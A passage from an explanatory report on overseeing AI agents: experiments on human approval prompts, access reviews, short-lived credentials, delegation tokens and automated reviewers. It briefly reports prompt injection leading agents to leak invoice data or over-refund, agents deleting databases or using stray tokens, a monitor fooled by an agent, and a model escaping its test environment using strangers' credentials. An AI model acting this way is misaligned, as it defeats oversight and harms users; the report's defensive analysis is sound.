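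At the lower rate, the reviews cost $10.40 and prevent only 70 cents of damage, even counting everyone's losses, so reviewing every identity equally would be a waste. This doesn't apply to the most dangerous accounts, because one breach there could cost far more than the average, while a day of review costs $500.

The Drift and npm breaches both harmed many outsiders, who could do little to prevent them. A Drift customer could limit what its token could do, but could not make Salesloft review its own systems more carefully.

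Audits shift some of the cost back to the company, because an unexplained service account can produce a bad finding before anyone exploits it. But a company can avoid the finding with a ten-second review. Catalini and colleagues propose liability rules under which companies that deploy unverified agents pay for the damage. Insurers would then have a reason to ask how companies check their agents and to charge careless companies more. To set premiums, they would need standard incident reports and reliable records of what agents did.

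Liability works only if a victim can show whose agent caused the loss. Shared service accounts and borrowed logins make this difficult, and Guda and colleagues found that responsibility became unclear when one agent passed work to another. A company that keeps poor records might therefore escape a claim that a more careful competitor would have to pay. To avoid rewarding poor records, courts or lawmakers could presume that a company is responsible for any action taken with its credentials unless its records show otherwise. The presumption would also apply to companies whose credentials were stolen from a supplier, so they would need a way to recover the money from that supplier.

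## Experiments on people who approve agents' actions

Estimates of how many reviewers a company needs assume someone who spends ten seconds on an approval prompt, or five minutes on an account, usually makes the right decision. If that is wrong, hiring more reviewers will produce more approvals without improving safety much. Researchers can test the assumption by showing people requests they should refuse and counting the refusals.

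Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest such test. Before replacing most approval prompts in Claude Code with an AI model that allows or blocks each action, the company compared the model with people.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation focused on their answers to approval prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

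Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

| | Software blocked | Software allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the software alone. People refused 15% of the commands that the software blocked but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116), so the commands that the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with the software in place. They might do better if the software sent them only a few doubtful actions, or worse if they trusted it to have caught everything.

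Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The software's rate stayed the same. The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. But fatigue can't be the main explanation for the low overall rate, because even fresh testers approved five out of six dangerous commands. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline either, because testers who click "allow" quickly get through more prompts and are probably over-represented among those who had seen 50. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

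### How far to trust the 13.6%

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%, though the experiment's design could explain some of it.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it chose what counted as dangerous. If it picked the kinds of command that it had built the software to block, the 89% is too high. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the software missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. About nine misses are too few to prove that real cases are harder to catch than planted ones. They probably are, though, because an agent's real mistakes tend to look like reasonable ways of doing the job, while a planted command may have nothing to do with it.

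The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete a month of her own work. But people are usually more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and it is hard to say which effect was larger.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether everyone notices about one in seven or whether one tester in seven reads everything and the others read nothing. A company would need better prompts in the first case, but in the second it could look for the careful people and give them the job.

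Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. A tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts, so the testers' score of 13.6% suggests that people can tell dangerous commands from routine ones to some extent, but not nearly well enough.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic had reported earlier. A careful user of a good agent would also approve most prompts, so the high rate doesn't prove that nobody reads them. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 prompts in 1,000, and one can't tell from the rate whether the dangerous prompt is among them.

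The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely, which is plausible because a plan covers the whole task. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design, and a draft plan needs changes far more often than a single command does. The rejection rate therefore doesn't measure whether users would notice one dangerous step in a long plan.

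Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue, because changing them takes some effort. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, for example, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether. Some of these users may have been working on isolated machines where little could go wrong, but probably not all of them were.

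Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated reviewer in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

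This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Nobody assigned users to one mode or the other, so they may have done different work in each. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many it flagged in each mode. For example, if the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automated ones, 63 manual sessions and 72 automated ones would have contained serious harm, making it slightly more common with the automated reviewer.

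### Prompts that explain the consequence

People may approve a dangerous action because they aren't paying attention or because the prompt doesn't give them enough information. In some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information helps.

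In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy individual invoice lines into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. A reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file with what the agent did several steps earlier.

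Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them harmful. Twenty people used each of four versions of the prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
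| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the last version had 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than the one before it, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Where the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each version.

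The better prompts also take longer to review and lead people to refuse more harmless requests. Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 requests, one of which is harmful. At the rates in the experiment, with the short description she would take four and a half hours, have a 45% chance of catching the harmful request and refuse about 83 harmless ones. With the version that states the consequence, she would have a 76% chance of catching it, but she would take more than nine hours and refuse about 142 harmless requests. People who seldom see a harmful request would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds, so these figures are not forecasts. Still, it would be practical for a company to use prompts like these for important decisions, but not for every action.

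Every statement about consequences in the experiment was correct, but in practice software would have to work out the consequences. Hossain and colleagues tested their software separately on 120 violations. It recognised 107, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge six. A clear, confident statement that is wrong could easily reassure a reviewer, and Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice such errors.

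### Rules that users write in advance

If frequent prompts tire people, users could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who do not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assistant's assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

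Participants who decided on every action blocked 60% of the seven. In another group, an automated reviewer handled eight actions and left ten to the participants, who blocked 54%. Participants who began by writing their own rules blocked 40%.

The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, the participant chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, and usually said yes when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two of the seven actions without affecting any of the assigned tasks, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

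In the group with the automated reviewer, the software passed all seven overreaching actions on to a person, so every one that went ahead did so because a participant approved it. These participants saw ten prompts instead of eighteen but did no better than those who saw them all. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't contradict the decline Anthropic reported after 50, but it does show that fewer prompts don't automatically lead to better decisions.

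Some of the approvals were not mistakes, because an action can go beyond the task and still be welcome. Of the participants who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would appreciate. The approvals are more telling when they came from participants who had answered "never" to a similar question before the day began. Their own rules later led the assistant to ask them about such an action in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but it is also easier to be strict about a hypothetical purchase than to refuse an assistant that is offering help.

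Yan added extra participants to the rule-writing group after the random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. No real money or messages were at stake. Participants felt equally in control in all three groups, so a company will learn little about how many bad actions its staff stop by asking them whether they feel in control of their agents.

### What developers say they do

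For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to approve everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

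In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If Anthropic's testers had worked this way, they would probably have caught far more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. People may overestimate how careful they are, or they may look closely at the right requests but not recognise the danger. The survey's respondents were volunteers, some of them from online forums about AI agents, so they may also be unusually interested in permissions.

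Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Someone who clicks "allow" forty times may just have a deadline. If software learned from those clicks and stopped asking, it would turn a moment of inattention into standing access. Refusals can also be ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, it stopped asking and took a different approach, and he couldn't tell whether that approach respected his refusals.

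An approval setting doesn't guarantee that a person sees each action, either. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, analysed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, but did not test users. The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between constant prompts and an automated reviewer that users could barely control. When the Claude chatbot was set to "Needs approval", the software itself once approved the creation of an email draft. ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail without the permission that its ordinary chat mode required.

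In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated checks would become the default in most Claude apps for subscribers on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users will see fewer approval prompts, but the change won't help those who want more say over what the automated reviewer allows.

### Experiments on access reviews

Access reviews involve the same kind of repeated yes-or-no decision. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) found in interviews that reviewers struggle with the number of permissions, their technical complexity, how often reviews happen and cases that don't fit the rules. They then designed a review screen that brought together information about users, their jobs and their access, and compared it with two commercial products in an experiment with 340 participants. People worked faster with the new screen in five of seven tasks, but were more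 accurate in only one and less accurate in another. A thesis, *User-centered design of identity and access management*, describes a version of the experiment with 430 participants and reports the same gains.

In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (2024), Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues asked 102 students in Germany to review 160 permissions each for a fictional marketing department. Half of the permissions were unnecessary, and a one-page description of the teams and their tasks gave enough information to identify them. The students took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per permission. Judging from the reported averages, they removed about 61 of the 80 unnecessary permissions and about 9 of the 80 necessary ones. Unnecessary permissions made up 21.6% of those that remained, down from 50% before the review.

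The screen preselected "accept" for every permission for some students and "reject" for others. These preset answers saved five to seven minutes but did not improve the result. After the review, 21% of the remaining permissions were unnecessary when the preset was "accept" or when there was no preset, and 23% when it was "reject". Only two students kept every preset answer. This is mildly reassuring about review tools that recommend an answer, but a manager reviewing 2,000 accounts to a deadline has more reason to accept every recommendation than a student reviewing 160.

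Real reviewers seem to remove much less. Baumer and colleagues cite a case study in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they reviewed, while ten experts estimated that an average of 23% of permissions are excessive at medium-sized and large organisations. If that estimate applied to the organisation in the case study, its reviewers caught at most about one in twenty excessive permissions. But nobody seems to have established how many of its permissions were excessive. A company that had cleaned up its accounts three months earlier might be right to revoke only 1.2%, so a low revocation rate should be interpreted as cautiously as a high approval rate.

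Two of the four authors work for Nexis, which makes the review software used in the experiment. This is a reason for some caution, although the main finding about preset answers does little to promote the software.

A prompt interrupts someone who wants to finish a task, while a manager can set aside an hour for an access review and look at similar accounts together. Anthropic's 13.6% therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how many bad permissions managers notice. The finding from the prompt experiments that people decide better with more information probably applies to access reviews too, because a manager who doesn't know what an account is for has the same problem as a user who sees only a file name. Attention may also decline over a long list, but neither access-review experiment reports whether it did.

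More importantly, Baumer's students reviewed employees' access, not machine identities. They had a page that explained what each team did, and the surveys on ownership and inventories suggest that most companies have nothing like it for their service accounts. A manager can guess that a graphic designer doesn't need the payroll system, but she can't guess what an account named after a cancelled project still does. Reviews of machine identities are therefore likely to go worse than the students' did.

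### Fewer, larger and better explained decisions

People did much better in some of these experiments than in others:

| Experiment | How common were cases that people should have refused? | Share of them that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% |
| Yan, deciding on every action | 39% of actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% of requests | 45% |
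| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 50% of requests | 76% |
| Baumer and colleagues | 50% of permissions | About 76% |

The lowest rate comes from the experiment in which bad cases were rarest. Rarity is a likely cause, though the tasks and participants differ too much to prove it. People expect the next request to be like the ones they have just seen, so after approving fifty routine commands they don't expect a harmful one. Daily use of an agent is more like Anthropic's experiment than the others, so a company shouldn't expect its staff to catch 60% or 76% of harmful actions.

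The case against asking a person to approve every action is therefore fairly strong. Anthropic's big experiment found a very large gap, and Salerno's interviews and users' own settings support the same conclusion. Even if developers working on their own code rejected dangerous commands at three times the measured rate, they would still approve more than half of them.

There is less evidence about what should replace it. Better explanations have the most direct support, because Hossain and colleagues changed only the prompt and harmful approvals fell by more than half. But each version had only twenty users, and half of the requests were harmful. The main evidence for fewer decisions is the decline after 50 prompts, which selection may have exaggerated, and Yan found no benefit from reducing the number of prompts from eighteen to ten.

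The evidence is weakest for having people make larger decisions, such as approving a plan instead of each command. The high rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but no experiment has tested whether people notice a dangerous step planted in a plan. A decision can also be too large. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points, because an early mistake could otherwise spoil everything that followed. A clerk who approved a whole day's refunds at once would have the same problem.

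Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is reasonable because such changes are rare and a mistake can do serious damage, but Anthropic's experiment did not test whether people review them well. A company can test this by copying Anthropic's method. If the billing company sends its clerks only refunds above $500, with the customer's message and payment history on the same screen, it can add a few false requests each month and count how many the clerks refuse. Knowing that some requests are tests also gives clerks a reason to keep reading them.

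## Controls that work without a person checking each case

Even with better prompts, people will miss many harmful actions when those actions are rare. Companies therefore have good reason to use controls that don't require anyone's attention when a program gets access. The largest example is web certificates, which websites use to prove to browsers that they control their addresses. Many companies have renewed their certificates by hand about once a year, but an industry rule is now making that impractical.

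### Certificates that last 47 days

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a web certificate from 398 days to 47. According to the forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 issuers voted in favour, five abstained and none opposed it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. The limit falls in steps until March 2029, and *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) lists the dates.

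A certificate records facts that were true on the day of issue. If the company later sells its web address or loses the private key, the issuer should revoke the certificate. But revocation works only if somebody reports the problem, the issuer acts and the browser checks for the revocation. The Forum considers this process too slow and unreliable. Browsers enforce an expiry date without any of those steps. Access reviews have the same weakness as revocation, because a reviewer can mark access as unnecessary without anyone removing it.

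Palo Alto Networks warns that renewing 1,000 certificates by hand will take 48,000 hours a year, up from 4,000. These figures are based on the assumptions that each renewal takes four hours and that each certificate will need twelve renewals a year instead of one. Although they appear in a survey report, they are the company's own "quick math", not respondents' estimates. CyberArk's *The next identity frontier* had already used them as a hypothetical example.

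Twelve looks too high, because eight renewals a year are enough for a 47-day certificate. However, Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, a notice from a non-profit issuer, recommends renewing about two-thirds of the way through a certificate's life. That would be every 31 days. A careful company would also have renewed its 398-day certificates early, though, so the old workload should be higher too:

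| Limit in force from | Maximum lifetime | Hours a year, renewing on the last day | Hours a year, renewing two-thirds of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | 398 days | 3,700 | 5,500 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 7,300 | 11,000 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 14,600 | 21,900 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 31,100 | 46,600 |

On either schedule the work grows about 8.5 times, rather than twelve. Staff who renew certificates every month would probably also get faster at it. If they cut the time to half an hour per renewal, the last figure would fall to about 5,800 hours, which is still between three and four full-time jobs spent on work that software can do.

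Software on a web server asks the issuer for a certificate and proves that it controls the web address, for example by placing a code from the issuer on the site. It then installs the certificate and repeats the process before the certificate expires. Let's Encrypt (2025) reports that it often issues ten million certificates a day this way. If a person spent four hours on each one, that would take five million people working eight hours a day.

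Automation works so well here because software can check what the issuer needs to know, which is whether this server controls this address. Software can also enforce a rule on whether a billing agent may read salaries, but somebody has to decide on the rule first.

In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 71% of companies had not fully automated even the easy case, certificate renewal and monitoring. *Certificate Management at 47-day Speed* (2026), a survey of 1,001 decision makers by DigiCert, which sells certificates, found that the most common obstacle was old systems that don't work with the automation (25%), followed by budget (21%).

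### When renewal breaks

An expired certificate can cut off a working service. In DigiCert's survey, 34% of organisations reported an outage from an expired certificate. CyberArk's figure is 72% in a year, but it includes any outage related to certificates. Neither figure shows whether shorter lifetimes cause more outages. DigiCert ran its survey in May 2026, before the first certificates issued under the 200-day limit had to expire, around 1 October.

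Automatic renewal prevents outages caused by a forgotten expiry date, but it can fail in other ways. Tse (2026), in *Post Mortem*, describes such a failure at ImprovMX, the email company he owns. In April 2026 the staff made a mistake while replacing the credential that their renewal software used, and nobody noticed that the software could no longer renew certificates. An outside monitoring service should have warned them that a certificate was about to expire, but it didn't. The certificate expired on 14 May, and many customers couldn't send email for about six hours. The company found out from a report about departing customers, one of whom had mentioned the certificate.

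Replacing old credentials is good security practice, but here it caused the outage. Tse's team found the cause within 12 minutes of starting to look, so almost all of the delay came from not knowing there was a problem. He plans to add the company's own alerts for failed renewals and certificates close to expiry.

Simpler mistakes can also let certificates expire. A program set to renew every 60 days works with Let's Encrypt's usual 90-day certificates, but once certificates last only 45 days, it will leave a site without a valid one for 15 days out of every 60. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* schedules that change for February 2028. When customers lost access to Microsoft 365 email in August 2026, error messages suggested that Microsoft had failed to renew a certificate, according to Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026).

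Automation also makes many companies depend on the same issuer. In May 2026, Let's Encrypt temporarily stopped issuing certificates after it found that some of its intermediate certificates broke an industry rule (*2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU*, 2026). A short pause does little harm if customers renew early. A site that renews a 45-day certificate after 30 days has 15 days to spare, but one that renews a six-day Let's Encrypt certificate after four days has only two. Shorter lifetimes therefore leave less time to fix a problem at the issuer, though they also limit how long a thief can use a stolen key.

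### Short-lived credentials for verified software

The billing company can apply the same idea to its dispute agent. Suppose the agent's container starts with no password or key. The container requests a credential from an identity service, which checks what software is making the request, on which machine and in which cloud account. If these details match an entry that an engineer registered earlier, the service issues a certificate or token that lasts an hour. The agent uses it to authenticate to the payment system, and the software fetches a new one before it expires.

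Nobody has to store, replace or cancel a secret any more. This also removes much of the fear of breaking something, which keeps many companies from changing old credentials. A program that can't handle a new credential fails within an hour of launch, while the engineer who wrote it is still paying attention.

An engineer must still decide which software gets an entry, what it may do and who owns it, and somebody must delete the entry when the company no longer needs the agent. The entry gives the agent standing access, even though each credential is short-lived. Access reviews should therefore cover the entries, which are far fewer than the credentials issued from them.

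A short-lived credential doesn't stop an agent from misusing its access while the credential is valid. An agent that makes one wrong refund every ten seconds can make 360 in an hour. Otsuka and colleagues write that this kind of identity "authenticates the container and not the content." It proves that a trusted program is running, but not what the program will do next. An attacker who controls the container can also keep requesting new credentials. If the identity service fails, every program that depends on it may lose access within the hour.

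The evidence for short-lived credentials comes mostly from leaks. The temporary tokens that the first Shai-Hulud worm exposed expired on their own, while most of the old leaked secrets that GitGuardian retested still worked. The token that PocketOS's coding agent found in an unrelated file would probably have been useless if it had lasted only an hour. But nobody seems to have compared breach rates at similar companies with and without short-lived credentials.

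### Tokens that name the user and the agent

The dispute agent also needs a way to act for a particular clerk without borrowing her login. Suppose she may refund up to $1,000, read payments and change customers' addresses. The agent may refund up to $500 and read payments. She asks it to settle one customer's double payment, and an authorisation server issues a token that names her as the user and the agent as the actor. The token should allow only what all three of these have in common:

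token's permissions = clerk's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what the task needs.

The agent can now read this customer's payments and refund up to $500. If it starts a second agent to compare bank records, it exchanges its token for a read-only one. Later tokens cannot add permissions, so no agent in the chain can get more access than the clerk delegated.

This prevents the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Without such a token, a clerk who may refund at most $100 could have the agent issue a $500 refund.

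With the token, the log shows both names, so an investigator does not have to work out afterwards who was behind a refund. The token also means that nobody has to check the permissions of each new sub-agent. The company still has to decide which rights its clerks may delegate and for how long, and the clerk has to decide whether the task is suitable for an agent.

An agent with narrow permissions can still use them for the wrong purpose. If a customer's message contains hidden instructions to refund $499 more than she is owed, the agent may follow them using a valid token. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation because it lets an outsider use the agent's authority. They propose that the system check where the instruction came from as well as what the token allows.

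They also list how to limit the combined effect of permitted actions as one of two main unsolved problems. Twenty refunds of $500 could each be within an agent's permissions and still cost $10,000 in total. In larger systems, one agent may receive tokens from two others. If one token lets it read customer records and the other lets it send email, the agent can email customer records to a stranger, even though each token is narrower than the one it was derived from.

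The case for these tokens is based mainly on logic and on incidents where borrowed logins made it unclear who had acted. Many companies couldn't use them yet. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, which identify neither the user nor the agent. Only 21.9% treated agents as independent identities.

### Access for one refund

Even a narrow token can remain valid after the task is done. Under just-in-time access, the dispute agent starts the day without permission to issue refunds. To refund a $480 payment, it sends a request to a policy engine, a program that applies the company's rules. The engine looks up the payment, confirms that the customer paid twice and checks that nobody has already refunded her. It then permits the agent to issue only this refund, within the next ten minutes. The permission ends once the money has been sent.

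Surapani and colleagues argue that every system should decide whether to allow access when the agent calls a tool, instead of relying on broad access granted at start-up. A reviewer would then find few unused permissions, because most permissions would exist only while the agent was using them.

People must write rules in advance instead of reviewing each refund. They have to decide what proves a double payment, how large a refund the engine may allow, and what happens to a customer who paid once from each of two banks. If the rules are too strict, customers will wait for refunds they deserve. An engineer under pressure may then add a permanent exception, which would bring back standing access.

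The engine also needs information that the agent can't change. If the agent writes "paid twice" in the case file and the engine reads only that file, the agent is in effect approving its own request. The engine should read the payment records directly instead. A fraudster may still get past this check by making a real double payment with a stolen card.

Okta had restricted the IP addresses from which its Drift token could be used, so the token was useless to the attackers who stole it. This is the best evidence that rules checked at the moment of use can stop a real attack, though it is only one company's account, and the rule limited where the token could be used rather than granting access for a single task. But a review of Okta's permissions would probably have left the token in place, because Okta was still using Drift.

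Managers surveyed by Palo Alto Networks estimated that, on average, 39% of privileged access was just-in-time or otherwise involved no standing privilege. Most of them applied the term "privileged" only to people, so the share for machine identities could be much lower. In the same survey, 56% of organisations said they could not effectively enforce continuous least privilege for service accounts.

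### A reviewer made of software

Fixed rules can't cover everything a customer might write. An automated reviewer checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it can use an AI model to judge cases outside those rules. It might allow a $40 refund to the card the customer used and block one to a card she has never used. If she writes that her late husband made the second payment, the reviewer could pass the case to a clerk.

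This removes most approval prompts. One busy dispute agent can produce 50,000 requests a year. If the software sends 5% of those to clerks, they have 2,500 to review, which takes about 83 hours at two minutes each. But the clerks' workload grows as the company adds agents. With 100 equally busy agents, the reviews would take more than 8,000 hours a year, enough work for five full-time clerks.

People must still choose the limits, settle the doubtful cases, and decide how strict the reviewer should be. A stricter reviewer will stop more bad refunds but also delay more good ones.

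The evidence for automated reviewers is stronger than for the other three controls, because Anthropic tested its own reviewer against people and it caught many more dangerous commands than they did. But Anthropic also found that one of its monitors missed a break-in because it relied on the agent's incorrect assessment that the environment was simulated. A customer could try to exploit the same weakness with a message written to mislead both the agent and its reviewer.

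Referring a case to a person isn't always safe. Participants in Yan's experiment approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that the software referred to them. If the company already knows that an action, such as deleting payment records, is unacceptable, the software should block it outright.

### What companies can use now

Companies can already buy or build parts of all four controls, but the standards for combining products from different suppliers are incomplete. Otsuka and colleagues compared the standards in April 2026, so some drafts may have advanced since.

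| Standard or project | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives running software a short-lived identity | Ready for production, but does not cover permissions |
| OAuth 2.0 | Lets a user delegate access to a program | In use; handles one delegation well, but not a chain |
| Model Context Protocol | Connects AI models to tools | In wide use; supports OAuth but leaves identity to other standards |
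| A2A, from Google | Lets agents find and contact each other | Available, but leaves identity and permissions to other standards |
| AIMS | Combines existing standards into a design for agent identity | Draft with unfinished security sections |
| OpenID Foundation's work on agents | Separates an agent acting for a user from the user | Proposals |
| NIST's concept paper on agent identity | Sets out five areas of work | No instructions for putting it into practice |

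AIMS is a draft that individuals submitted to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Submission doesn't mean that the group has endorsed it. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which is a programme for developing standards rather than a tool that a company can install.

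SPIFFE is the most practical of these for the billing company today. Vault, HashiCorp's software for managing secrets, supports it. The biggest gap is in delegation, because no deployed standard exists for verifying a token that has passed through several agents. The OpenID proposals would rely on a method that asks the user for consent separately, and Otsuka and colleagues doubt that it can keep up with autonomous agents. The method would also bring back the approval prompts that these controls are supposed to reduce.

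The large cloud platforms already issue short-lived credentials to ordinary software. In Datadog's data, however, customers used only these credentials far more often on Amazon's cloud than on Microsoft's. Microsoft does give agents their own type of identity, with a named owner and sponsor. This solves a record-keeping problem inside Microsoft's directory, but a supplier's agent running elsewhere may still present only an API key.

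### Who checks the reviewer?

The main objection to automated review is that someone still has to check the software that does the reviewing. If software checks an agent's refunds because clerks can't, that software may be another AI model, which can also make mistakes. At ImprovMX, software renewed the certificates and other software was supposed to detect failed renewals. Both failed, and the company found out from a customer.

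Defenders can reply that one automated rule is easier to test than a million human approvals. A company could give its automated reviewer 3,000 false refund requests overnight. If the reviewer caught all of them, the company could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of that kind. A clerk who received three test requests a month would need 83 years to complete the same test. Her results would also vary with fatigue, while the company could repeat the software's test under the same conditions.

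This reply is most convincing for simple rules. An engineer can prove that a program never refunds more than the customer paid, whatever the customer writes. But engineers can only test an AI model's judgement on examples, and they have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

The 95% also applies only to requests like those in the test, and fraudsters will look for requests the company didn't think of. A story that fools the automated reviewer will probably work again, and fraudsters can share it, whereas a second clerk may refuse a story that fooled the first. A single weakness in the automated reviewer can therefore cost more than many unrelated human errors.

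A fixed limit enforced outside the reviewer reduces this risk. If the payment system stops all of the agent's refunds once they reach $5,000 in a day, the reviewer's mistakes can cost at most $5,000 that day before someone has to look. On a busy day, the limit will delay refunds to honest customers. But it doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgement, and a clerk can test it in an afternoon.

Automated controls greatly reduce the work of oversight but don't eliminate it. Instead of checking 50,000 refunds, people have to check a set of rules, a collection of test cases and a random sample of the decisions. This is an improvement if somebody does the checking. A company that installs an automated reviewer and never tests it may be worse off than one where tired clerks review every refund, because it has no one left who might notice an odd one.

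### Registering agents under a legal owner

A company has a stronger reason to test its reviewer if it must pay for the reviewer's mistakes. Making it pay requires tracing an agent's actions to someone who can be held responsible. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity for this purpose, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Identifiable people would own it, but AI agents would run it. It could hold property and sign contracts, and anyone it harmed could sue it.

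Every official action of an A-corp would need a digital certificate identifying the A-corp. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. A payment company that receives an order with a valid certificate could look up the A-corp and find its owners. If the household agent started seventeen copies of itself, they would all still belong to one A-corp. The proposal includes a registry. Arbel and colleagues expect too few owners to register voluntarily, so they also discuss making registration compulsory.

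They call this connection to a person "thin" identity. It resembles the rules that require banks to know their customers, and it could work wherever the other party can insist on seeing a certificate before accepting a contract or payment. It would do less against break-ins. When Claude Mythos 5 left its test environment, it opened its own account and used strangers' credentials. An agent that does this doesn't need to present its owner's certificate. A thief could also steal a certificate, much as the attackers stole Drift's tokens, and the record would point to the wrong owner.

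Arbel and colleagues also want "thick" identity, which means separating AI agents into stable units with consistent goals so that the law can influence them directly. They argue that because agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, an AI manager would protect its A-corp's assets, avoid actions that lead to damages and share control only with agents whose goals match its own. Badly managed A-corps would run out of money. The argument is theoretical and assumes that agents plan far enough ahead to care about a future lawsuit. The coding agents that deleted databases within seconds showed little sign of such planning. An owner could also put risky agents into an A-corp with few assets, leaving victims with little to collect unless the law let them sue the owner as well.

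The billing company would gain little from an A-corp, because it is already a legal entity that customers can sue over a wrong refund. It would have trouble showing which agent issued the refund and for whom, so it needs separate agent identities and reliable logs whether or not anyone creates a registry.
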